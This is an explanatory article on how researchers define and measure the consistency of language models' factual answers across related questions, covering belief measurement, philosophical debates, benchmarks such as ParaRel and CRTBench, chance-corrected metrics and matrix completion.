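# Consistency of factual beliefs across related questions in language models

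## What it means for a model's answers to be consistent

A language model's answers are consistent if they could all be true at once, whether or not they are true. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them to look up facts. One model may answer millions of questions about overlapping subjects, most of them in separate conversations, and nothing in its design guarantees that the answers are consistent.

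In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) report that Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021, answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?", but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?". Any two of these answers are compatible, so the inconsistency appears only when all three are compared. It is then hard to say what the model believes about sparrows. However, "a bird has feet" can be read as a generic statement, which allows exceptions, just as a person can say without contradiction that birds fly and penguins do not. In their main test, Mitchell and colleagues used rules without exceptions, of the form "for every x, if x has this property, x has that one". Reading "a bird has feet" as such a rule is harmless in the sparrow example, but in other cases a verdict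 of inconsistency can depend a good deal on how the tester reads the question.

### Facts, questions and answers

An entity is the thing a question is about, such as France or Marie Curie. A relation is the kind of fact asked for, such as capital, birthplace or employer. A fact triple lists a subject, a relation and an object, in that order, as in (France, capital, Paris). One triple can be tested with many forms of question. A tester can ask "What is the capital of France?", offer four cities to choose from, ask whether "Paris is the capital of France" is true or false, or ask which country has Paris as its capital.

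There is also more than one way to get an answer from a model, and the usual one is to let it write. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, imagines a model that is given the text "long explanations of AI are" and assigns the next word a probability of 0.4 for "dull", 0.3 for "fascinating" and 0.3 for "irrelevant". Under greedy selection, the model always writes the most likely word, "dull". Commercial chatbots sample from these probabilities instead, so "dull" would appear about four times in ten. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a model's stated belief as a sampled response, which makes any single reply a noisy measurement.

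A researcher with access to the probabilities can skip the sampling. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, put the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probability of every reply that assents ("yes", "sure", "indeed") and of every reply that dissents, and ignore evasions:

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If "yes" has probability 0.6, "no" has 0.2 and refusals make up the rest, the credence in "yes" is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Researchers often convert a credence p into log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which here is log 3, or about 1.1. Log-odds are positive when "yes" is more likely, negative when "no" is more likely, and zero when the two are equally likely. Hofweber and colleagues warn that the method measures only revealed belief and would fail on a model that lies.

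The remaining option is to ask for a number, as in "How likely is it, from 0 to 1, that this is true?" The reply is a stated confidence, which is itself generated text. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat it as one of several measurements of an underlying degree of belief. In the best models they tested, it had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other replies, but in weak models it had much less. Stated confidence can also be inconsistent with a model's choices. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, a study of medical-style diagnosis problems, sets out conditions under which the probabilities a model reports cannot be the ones behind its choices.

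### Accuracy, calibration and repeated samples

Accuracy is a measure of whether answers match the world, so a model can be consistent and wrong. One that names Lyon as the capital of France in every question form, and denies that Paris is the capital, is an example. Macaw got two of its three answers right but was inconsistent. If every answer is true, the answers must also be consistent, because truths never contradict each other. Measuring consistency therefore gives a researcher extra information only where a model makes mistakes. Improving one property need not improve the other. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) proposes repairs for contradictions in simple orderings, but acknowledges that it has no effective way to make answers both self-consistent and true to reality.

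A calibrated model, which is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, can still contradict itself. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to each of twenty statements and fourteen are true, so its calibration is perfect. Eight of the statements could be four claims and their negations. Exactly four of those eight are true, so the calibration holds if ten of the other twelve are true. Yet the model has given 0.7 to both a claim and its negation four times. A model that gives 0.99 to each of a hundred claims and 0.01 to each negation doesn't contradict itself in this way, even if half the claims are false and it is therefore poorly calibrated.

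Consistency across related questions also differs from agreement between repeated samples. Under greedy selection, Macaw would deny that sparrows have feet every time, and this answer would still contradict its other answers. A model that samples its answers may say yes to a question seven times in ten and yes to its negation three times in ten. Its replies vary, but the underlying probabilities are consistent because they sum to one.

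For graded answers, probabilistic coherence takes the place of consistency. The test, which comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, starts with every combination of truth values that logic allows for the statements, written as 1 for true and 0 for false. The probabilities are coherent if they are a weighted average of those combinations. A claim and its negation allow only (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any weighted average of these adds up to 1, so giving both a probability of 0.7 is incoherent. Equivalently, their log-odds must add up to 0. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses de Finetti's theorem to define a penalty that is zero whenever a set of reported probabilities passes this test, and a model that passes cannot fail any other test of coherence on the same data. Passing does not show that the model's opinions are sensible, since a coherent set can be wildly false.

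### How questions constrain one another

Questions are related when their true answers limit one another, through meaning, logic or a shared entity. Seven kinds of relation recur in the research.

| Relation | Questions or statements | Answers that clash |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" / "*Hamlet* is the work of which playwright?" | Two different names |
| Negation | "Paris is in France." / "Paris is not in France." | "True" to both |
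| Reversal | "What did Valentina Tereshkova do first among women?" / "Who was the first woman in space?" | "Travelled to space" / some other name |
| Entailment | "Is a sparrow a bird?" / "Do all birds have feet?" / "Does a sparrow have feet?" | Yes / yes / no |
| Exclusion | "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" / "What is the capital of Georgia?" | "Tbilisi" to both |
| Composition | "In which city was Marie Curie born?" / "In which country is that city today?" / "In which present-day country was Marie Curie born?" | Warsaw / Poland / France |
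| Numerical constraint | "When was Marie Curie born?" / "When did she die?" / "How old was she when she died?" | 1867 / 1934 / 50 |

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) borrows its definition of entailment from propositional logic, where f entails g if g is true in every possible world in which f is true. Since nobody can list a model's possible worlds, the paper estimates entailment from how stable the model's answers are across different contexts, and treats that stability as a measure of credibility.

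Several of the constraints depend on background facts. The Tbilisi example, which Mitchell and colleagues use to explain their method, is a contradiction only because no city is the capital of both countries. The further rule that each country has only one capital fails for South Africa. Composition can combine facts from different dates without making this obvious. Warsaw belonged to the Russian Empire when Curie was born there, so "Russia" and "Poland" are both defensible answers to a loosely worded question about her country of birth. Numerical constraints cover orderings as well as sums. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* describes an error in which a model is asked how A relates to B but works out how B relates to A. It then swaps the names in its final answer without changing "before" to "after".

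### Three explanations of consistent answers

Suppose a model correctly answers twenty related questions about Marie Curie. It may be using a single stored record of her birthplace for every form of question. If so, changing that record would change all the answers that depend on it.

A model could give the same twenty answers by memorising a separate sentence for each question. Most of the factual text that developers use for training describes one world, so the memorised sentences would agree with each other. Such a model's answers should become inconsistent on questions that the text doesn't cover. Goldstein cites the "reversal curse" as an example: a model trained on the sentence that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space could not answer when asked who that first woman was. The failure was rarer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.

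A third possibility is that the model infers the answer when asked. It recalls Warsaw, recalls that Warsaw is in Poland, and derives the country. Its answers should then agree less as the number of steps grows, or when it cannot reason in writing. Smolin and Wilder found that written reasoning affects answers. For each of thirty cases, they sampled several passages of reasoning from the same model and took several probability reports after each passage. About half of the variation in the reports on a given case was associated with the preceding passage. Their cases were uncertain judgements, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and the share could well be smaller for plain facts.

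Models probably answer questions using a mixture of memory and computation. Tereshkova's name can't be calculated, so some memory has to be involved. But Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It tended to produce legal moves, although the game has far too many positions for a model to memorise them all.

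Agreement among answers does not distinguish between the three explanations, because different internal states can produce the same answer. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows this by bringing models to the same prediction along different routes and then giving them new evidence. One route was steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen contrary observations undid a steered prediction, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. A record of actual observations had a stronger effect than the vector, even where the answers had matched.

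### Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief

Here, a model's belief is a claim that the model treats as true in its answers and internal states, whether or not it is conscious. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would make an internal representation count as a belief. They look inside the model because its activations can be inspected, while the usual methods for measuring people's beliefs fail. An experimenter can offer a person a dollar if p or a dollar if q and see which bet the person takes, but a language model cannot collect the dollar. The paper proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree.

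The representation should be mostly accurate on questions we would expect the model to know the answer to, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. This is difficult to test because the questions have to concern settled facts, for which truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

Coherence requires a model's beliefs to be roughly logically consistent, or to obey the probability axioms if they come in degrees. Rewording a sentence should not change the model's judgment, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same answer. The representation should also extend to compound sentences, so a method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should work for the two joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences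 are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Coherence is a weak test of whether a representation tracks truth, though, because other properties of sentences also satisfy it, such as being believed by most Westerners. Herrmann and Levinstein think this is why truth probes that search only for coherence are fragile.

**Uniformity** means that one method of decoding a model's beliefs should work for cities, numbers and people. Without uniformity, nobody could read beliefs in a field where the right answers are unknown. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity in existing models.

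**Use.** The model has to use the representation when it produces text. In their example, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. The experimenter then shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence it was using the representation.

Consistent answers are most relevant to coherence, but they bear on it only indirectly, because the conditions concern what is inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how stable beliefs should be over time. This matters in practice because *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* defines a belief shift as any change in answers or actions that follows accumulated context, including reading not meant to persuade.

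### Whether coherence norms apply to models

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether standards of rationality apply to a language model, as they do to a person who holds contradictory beliefs, or don't apply, as with a toaster. They argue that the answer depends on the model's training. A belief is defective if it is false, but the states of a model trained only to predict text are defective if they predict the text badly. Because that text contradicts itself, a faithful model of it should too. Humans, they add, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. If developers train the model further to give truthful answers, its states are then meant to be true, and contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

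One argument for coherent degrees of belief, or credences, relies on a theorem of the philosopher James Joyce. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and truth values. Whichever is true, a model that gives 0.7 to both a claim and its negation scores 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, while one that gives 0.5 to each scores 0.50. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a worse Brier score than some coherent set, whichever claims are true, so anything that aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent.

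Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their argument, which is that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and this may differ from what is true. Contradictions in a truthfulness-trained model are also ambiguous evidence, because the model may have failed a norm of rationality or may have faithfully learned contradictory text. In companion work, members of the same group trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of contradiction, and its probabilities appeared to track that amount. They read the result as largely favouring effective norms of rationality, although plain copying of the text would predict it equally well.

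Findings vary with the models and the tests. Betz and Richardson argued in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* that models trained on carefully designed artificial text hold coherent degrees of belief. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested general-purpose models on claims whose truth is undetermined and found the models incoherent.

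The philosophers Stoljar and Zhang draw the stronger conclusion from such failures that language models do not think. They argue that the models would be rational if they thought, but are not rational. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) counters with an "argument from irrationality", which holds that anything irrational is irrational because it does something irrational, and that doing so requires thinking.

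Goldstein's scepticism starts from how a model selects its answers. If a model gives horse A a 0.4 chance of winning a race, horse B 0.4, and "A or B" 0.8, its probabilities are coherent, but under greedy selection it answers no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B". With sampling in three separate conversations, this contradictory set of answers appears in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 29%, of trials. A sensible person forced to answer yes or no would also give these answers, and Goldstein grants that some readers may accept this result. Goldstein then turns to betting odds and choices, and contends that a next-word predictor is bound to accept sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, because it selects the description of an action that is most likely to follow the prompt, regardless of the action's value.

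This argument concerns ideal rationality, and belief may require much less coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough to make attributing beliefs useful, which is all that people achieve. Smolin and Wilder report that in the strongest models, a single number inferred for each case predicts the replies to sixteen different prompts fairly well. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still decline to call this "belief".

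Goldstein's argument is also strongest across separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and keep to them, so a single conversation might count as a believer even if the model as a whole does not. Wilder raises the same question about personas, which affects which answers an experimenter can treat as contradicting each other. If the persona is the believer, a model that says the Earth is round when playing an astronomer and denies it when playing a flat-Earther has not contradicted itself.

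## Measuring agreement between related answers

To measure consistency, a tester asks a model related questions and counts how often the answers conflict. The tester starts from facts, usually triples from a database such as Wikidata, and writes several questions about each one. For instance, "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ..." should both be completed with the name of the network that first showed the television series *Homeland*. A test of inference needs a question for each premise and another for the conclusion.

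The tester asks each question in a new conversation that contains none of the model's other answers. The tester should also keep the model's settings fixed. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* reports that four models contradicted themselves about twice as often when surface-level settings changed between related questions. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn that a high temperature, which makes word choice more random, forces the model to produce words it normally wouldn't and may exaggerate its inconsistency.

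Comparing answers is easy for yes/no questions and harder for names. "Showtime" and "the Showtime network" are the same answer, while "Glasgow" and "Scotland" are different but compatible answers when the question is where someone was born. Some researchers make the model choose from a fixed list. Others use a second model to judge whether two answers contradict each other, which adds that model's mistakes to the results.

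### Pairs, sets and implied answers

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of answers that match. A question worded n ways gives n(n−1)/2 pairs, so five wordings give ten. If a model answers "Showtime" to four of the five wordings and "NBC" to the fifth, six of the ten pairs match and pairwise agreement is 60%. This measure works well for paraphrases but can miss a contradiction that takes three answers to produce, like Macaw's about sparrows. According to *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026), pairwise checks alone can never certify that a whole set is consistent, and in the worst case the number of checks needed is exponential.

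A stricter measure is the share of question sets whose answers contain no contradictions. Under this measure, a single answer of "NBC" makes the whole *Homeland* set fail, and larger sets have more chances to fail. Many benchmarks pass a set only if every answer in it is correct. This is simple to score, but it counts a consistently wrong model as inconsistent.

A tester can measure consistency on inferences by counting how often a model affirms the premises but then denies the conclusion. Suppose a model affirms all the premises in 800 of 1,000 inferences, then denies the conclusion in 120 of those 800. Its inconsistency rate is 120/800, or 15%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 12%, and would make a model that rejects many premises look more consistent because it has fewer opportunities to fail. Novikova and colleagues found no standard way of measuring consistency, so percentages from different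 benchmarks are rarely comparable.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two accurate answers agree because both are right, even if nothing in the model connects them. Take two yes/no wordings of a question, each answered correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both answers are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Since there is only one wrong answer to a yes/no question, two wrong answers also match, and the wordings agree 68% of the time. A corrected score measures how far the observed agreement goes beyond this:

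corrected score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If observed agreement is 90% and chance agreement is 68%, the score is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A score of zero means that the answers agree only as often as they would if their errors were independent, and a score of one means that they always agree. For open questions, two wrong answers rarely match, so chance agreement is closer to 64%, and an observed agreement of 90% gives a score of about 0.72.

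Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, apply a similar correction to whole sets. They consider n pairs of related questions, of which a model answers a questions correctly in total and gets both questions right in c pairs. If the a correct answers were scattered at random, the probability of exactly c fully correct pairs would be:

P(c | a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

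Here *C*(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* items from *n*. The first factor counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs, the second counts the ways to choose the pairs with exactly one correct answer, and the power of two counts the ways to choose which answer in each of those pairs is correct. The denominator counts the ways to place *a* correct answers among 2*n* questions. Summing the probabilities for *c* and all lower values gives what Johnson and Marasović call relative consistency, the chance that an equally accurate model with errors scattered at random would get *c* or fewer pairs fully correct.

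In an example with 100 pairs of questions, one model answers 65% of questions correctly and gets 45 pairs fully right, while another answers 75% correctly and gets 55 pairs fully right. The second is the better model to use, but its relative consistency is 37%, compared with 93% for the first. If errors were scattered randomly, the second model would get about 56 pairs right (0.75² ≈ 0.56), slightly more than it does, and the first would get about 42, fewer than it does. Real systems can also combine higher accuracy with lower relative consistency. A grammar parser and a reading-comprehension model each got about 17% of their pairs fully right. The parser answered 55% of individual questions correctly and had a relative consistency near zero, while the reading model answered 40% correctly and reached 98%.

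Both corrections assume that all questions are equally difficult, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge. If a model always answers correctly on half the facts and has a 60% chance of being right on each of the others, its accuracy is still 80%, but its answers to two wordings of a question agree 76% of the time even when the errors are otherwise independent. This gives a corrected score of 0.25. A modest positive score may therefore mean only that the model knows some facts better than others.

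### ParaRel and other early tests

In 2021, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 paraphrases covering 38 relations, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They tested BERT and two related families, early language models that fill in a blank in a sentence, and restricted each blank to a list of plausible answers. They measured consistency only for the 31 relations with a single right answer. They excluded "shares a border with", for example, because a model asked about Greece may name Albania once and Bulgaria the next time and be right both times.

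The larger version of BERT gave the same answer to both paraphrases in 61% of pairs. It answered 48% of questions correctly in their standard wording, but only 30% correctly in every wording. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation was perfectly consistent but right only 23% of the time, so agreement across paraphrases cannot by itself be evidence of knowledge. However, BERT's agreement was higher for facts it got right in at least one wording (65%) than for facts it never got right (48%).

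Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *The Queen of England is not England's Queen*, tested whether models answer consistently when a relation is reversed. They asked a model to complete a statement such as "The capital of Malta is ...", then inserted its answer into the reversed statement. If the model said Berlin, it then had to complete "The capital of ... is Berlin", and it passed if it said Malta, even though both answers are false. They also ran the test in the other direction, starting from the object. Models that fill in blanks passed between 10% and 17% of the time. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which predict text from left to right, passed 2% to 7% of the time, even though they only had to choose from a list. Adding a Wikipedia paragraph that stated the fact raised the blank-filling models' pass rates to between 31% and 50%.

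These low scores overstate how often the models contradicted themselves. For example, a model might say that the University of Bern is located in Bern, then fill the blank in "... is located in Bern" with the railway station. Both answers are correct, so they are not inconsistent. Youssef and colleagues removed other correct answers from the options, but could remove only those listed in their dataset. Most models did well on the two relations where each object has exactly one subject, such as capitals. The low averages come mainly from relations where a different answer is not necessarily a contradiction.

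In later work, larger models and access to documents both increased agreement. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) measured pairwise agreement on a corrected version of ParaRel with 30 relations. Agreement rose from 0.67 in LLaMA with 7 billion parameters to 0.71 with 65 billion, about one percentage point per doubling in size. Atlas, a model with 330 million parameters that looks up twenty Wikipedia passages for each question, reached 0.74. It scored 0.60 without the passages, but its developers had not trained it to answer without them.

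Retrieved passages raised Atlas's agreement between wordings from 0.60 to 0.74, but they also raised its accuracy on the standard wording from 0.41 to 0.80. If Atlas had been equally accurate on every wording and its errors had been independent, agreement would have been at least 0.64 with the passages and 0.17 without them, because two correct answers always agree. The increase in agreement is therefore no evidence that retrieval made Atlas more consistent than its accuracy would predict. Even with the passages, Atlas was right in every wording for only 42% of facts.

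### ConsistencyBench

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduced ConsistencyBench in 2026. It tests whether a model's answers to different questions are logically consistent, whereas ParaRel tests whether a model gives the same answer to paraphrases of a question. ConsistencyBench contains 493 sets of logically connected questions, 1,904 questions in all, in six categories of formal and commonsense reasoning. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it accepts every link in a chain of reasoning but rejects the conclusion, or if it affirms "if it is raining, the ground is wet" but denies the equivalent contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

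The test covered eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-R1. Surprisingly, GPT-4.1 did best, ahead of the much newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly, but only 46.7% of its sets of related answers were consistent. Across the models, the gap between these two figures ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points.

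Much of that 36-point gap would appear even if the model's errors were independent. The sets contain 3.86 questions on average, so a model that is right 83% of the time with independent errors would get every answer right in about 0.83^3.86, or 49%, of sets. If ConsistencyBench passes a set only when every answer is correct, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than this. If the benchmark also passes sets with wrong but compatible answers, a model with independent errors would pass more than 49%, and GPT-4.1 falls further short. Either way, the gap doesn't show that GPT-4.1 reasons well about single questions and then fails in some additional way when they are combined. There is also no sign that its correct answers cluster within sets, though they should if it drew them from one coherent set of beliefs.

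*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* also proposes consistency-guided decoding, a repair that needs no further training. It checks the answers in a set using natural language inference, which classifies whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and changes answers that conflict. Across seventeen models, this raised the share of consistent sets by 6.6 points on average and individual accuracy by 2.8 points. GPT-4o gained the most, at 19.7 points. The rise in accuracy is reassuring because a repair could also remove contradictions by making all the answers wrong. It may also explain most of the average gain in consistency. If a model starts at 80% accuracy and its errors are independent, a 2.8-point rise in accuracy would increase the share of fully correct sets by about 6 points.

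The repair requires knowing which questions are related, and a user who asks them weeks apart does not know this. Other methods use a logical solver to choose between conflicting answers. Huang, Hou and colleagues describe a separate method with a similar name in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*. It compares a model's answers to a claim and to its negation.

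### Newer tests of frontier models

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) breaks results down by model and type of rewording. Its benchmark, CRTBench, has 350 families of five questions: a base question and four rewordings. A model can answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined", and a family counts as consistent only if all five answers are right. In the table, "high reasoning" means the model was run at a high reasoning-effort setting. Each of the last five columns gives the percentage of families in which the model correctly answered both the base question and that column's rewording.

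| Model | Base question | All five | Passive voice | Negation | "All" and "some" | Double negation | Contrapositive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 90.0 | 84.6 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 70.0 | 92.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 99.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
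| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 94.0 | 96.9 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 83.1 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 98.6 |

Most models had little trouble when a sentence was reworded in the passive voice. GPT-5.4-mini failed far more often when the rewording added or moved a negation, and it got 28% of contrapositives wrong. The percentages imply about 163 failures across 139 families, so it failed only one rewording in most of the families it answered inconsistently. Because it answered nearly every base question correctly, its low score for whole families reflects difficulty with the logic of the rewordings much more than ignorance of the facts.

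More reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini a great deal but left GPT-5.4's overall score unchanged at 86.6%, because large gains and losses cancelled out. GPT-5.4's consistency on nested negations, such as "Is it not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals?", rose from 50% to 94%. Its consistency on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%, because it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, always wrongly, compared with five without the extra reasoning. Telling the models to think step by step raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by only 1.4 points and did not change GPT-5.4's.

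Other tests count how often a model affirms premises but denies a conclusion that follows from them. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* presents 3,200 groups of questions in which a model judges premises and conclusions separately. Seven models made this error at rates of 17% to 58%, depending on the depth and structure of the reasoning. Two remedies, repeating each question and reminding the model of the premises before asking about the conclusion, roughly halved the rate for the best models. GPT-4's rate fell from 18.7% to 9.1%. With the reminder, the questions are no longer independent, so the improvement partly measures how well the model reasons from text in its prompt.

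Some older consistency benchmarks have become too easy. *LogiConBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast exceed 95% accuracy on them. In the hardest task it reports, a model must list every way to label several statements true or false without contradiction. GPT-5 got the list exactly right in 34% of cases, while most of the other models stayed below 1%. This task tests whether a model can work out which combinations are consistent, not whether it gives consistent answers in separate conversations.

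A test can also measure consistency separately from accuracy. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions in which any first choice is acceptable and only later choices can conflict with it. Larger size alone did not make models more consistent. Additional training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also increased logical failures, so an improvement on one kind of consistency test may not carry over to another.

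### Where false contradictions come from

A model with a yes-bias tends to say yes regardless of the question. If it says yes at random 90% of the time, its answers to two paraphrases match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, and it contradicts itself equally often by giving the same answer to a claim and its negation. Both rates come from the bias alone, so they don't show whether the model knows the fact or is confused about it. *LogiConBench* contains a real example of such a bias. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say whether a set of true/false labels for five statements was consistent, it was right for 95.1% of the consistent sets and 2.4% of the inconsistent ones, because it called almost everything consistent. Testers can expose this kind of bias by including equal numbers of questions whose correct answers are yes and no, and reporting results for the two groups separately.

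Declining to answer can make a model's consistency score too low or too high. CRTBench marks a family of questions as inconsistent if the model wrongly replies "cannot be determined" to one of them, even though declining to answer one wording does not contradict an answer to another. Under a rule that counts only contradictions, a model that always declines would score as perfectly coherent. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, therefore report a commitment score alongside consistency, which is the sum of the probabilities a model gives to a claim and to its negation. A model that gives little probability to either gets no credit for avoiding contradiction.

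Ambiguous wording is harder to spot. In English, "yes" in reply to "Is the ground not wet?" could mean that the ground is wet or that it isn't, so some apparent failures on negated questions may come from different readings of "yes". Apparent failures can also occur when a question has more than one acceptable answer. ParaRel's data, for example, list both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, a games console prototype. Hagström and colleagues found that twelve of their thirty relations had overlapping answer options, such as "biology" and "science" for a person's field of work. Elazar and colleagues say that answering with a city one time and its country another should not count as a contradiction, but exact word matching counts it as one. Clumsy templates also affected the results, for instance by producing "died at Edinburgh" instead of "died in Edinburgh".

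Answers can also differ because facts change. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and back again in 2022, so a model that answers "Astana" once and "Nur-Sultan" once may have named the right city both times. A retrieval system may find a recent article for one wording of a question and an old article for another. Hagström and colleagues reduced this risk by giving Atlas only Wikipedia text from 2017, which matches the date of the test facts. Specifying a year in the question avoids most of the problem.

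The most damaging mistakes are in the rules that connect the questions. Someone writing a test might assume that anyone who played for France's national football team was born in France, and then record a contradiction when a model correctly says that Patrick Vieira played for France and was born in Senegal. When real contradictions are rare, a few false rules can produce most of the recorded ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 question sets rely on a false rule, and a model answers all of those correctly but contradicts itself on 2% of the other 950. The test would record 69 contradictions, 50 of them false. Gu and Chen checked all their question families by hand but did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* uses Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, to certify its labels. This rules out errors in the formal logic, but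 Z3 cannot check whether the English sentences mean the same as the formulas.

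## Predicting missing answers with matrix and tensor completion

The tests described so far require someone to specify in advance which answers contradict each other, and a wrong rule produces false contradictions. Completion methods learn the connections from the answers instead. A tester arranges a model's answers in a table, hides some of them and tries to predict the hidden ones from the rest. Good predictions mean that the answers follow a shared pattern, though that pattern may not be consistent. An answer far from its prediction may contradict the others.

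### Building the test

The answer table has three dimensions: entity, relation and question form. Suppose the tester picks 200 countries, 30 relations and five question forms, which makes 30,000 cells. Each cell has to hold a number, so the tester turns every relation into a yes/no property by fixing its object. "Currency" becomes "uses the euro", and "continent" becomes "is in Europe". The cell for Portugal, "uses the euro" and the true-or-false form then holds the log-odds that the model gives to "true". The test has six steps:

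1. Ask every question in a separate conversation and record the log-odds of "yes".
2. Hide a random share of the cells, say 20%.
3. Fit a low-rank model to the visible cells only.
4. Predict the hidden cells and measure the average error.
5. Compare this error with that of simpler predictors, such as the average answer to the same question.
6. Repeat with other cells hidden, until every cell has had a turn.

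Completion suits regularities among facts. Many countries use the euro, for example, so the answers about some of them can help to predict the answers about others. Only one country has Paris as its capital, and no answer about Peru or Japan helps to predict which. A table made up entirely of such properties has one "yes" in each row and column, so its rank can be as high as the number of entities. Completion can predict an isolated fact in one question form only from the same fact in another form.

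### Rank and a worked example

A matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row. Every cell is then the product of one number for its row and one for its column:

x_ij = u_i × v_j

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The tester can turn the answer table into a matrix by laying the question forms side by side, so that each of the 150 columns is one property asked in one form. If this 200 by 150 matrix has rank three, it depends on only 3 × (200 + 150 − 3) = 1,041 free numbers. The 24,000 visible cells are more than enough to estimate them.

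According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a low-rank matrix can be completed because its rows and columns are highly correlated. *Blind Regression via Nearest Neighbors Under Latent Variable Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2017) cites proofs that roughly r × n × log n randomly chosen cells can be enough to complete a matrix with n rows and rank r. The proofs also require every pattern to be spread over many cells, because a pattern that appears in only one cell is lost when the tester hides that cell.

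In the following example, three claims are put to an imaginary model in three wordings, and one answer is missing.

| Claim | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Wellington is the capital of New Zealand | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | −1 | ? | −0.5 |

In the first two rows, wording 2 gives twice the log-odds of wording 1. A rank-one model applies the same ratio to the third row and predicts 2 × (−1) = −2, which is a probability of about 12% for "yes". If the rank-one model is right, wording 2 makes the language model's answers more extreme, whether they lean toward "yes" or "no".

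In a model of row and column effects, each claim and each wording instead adds a fixed amount. The visible cells average −0.75 in the third row, 3 in the second column and 1.125 overall. The prediction is −0.75 + 3 − 1.125 = 1.125, or about 75% for "yes". In this model, wording 2 pushes the answer towards "yes" for every claim.

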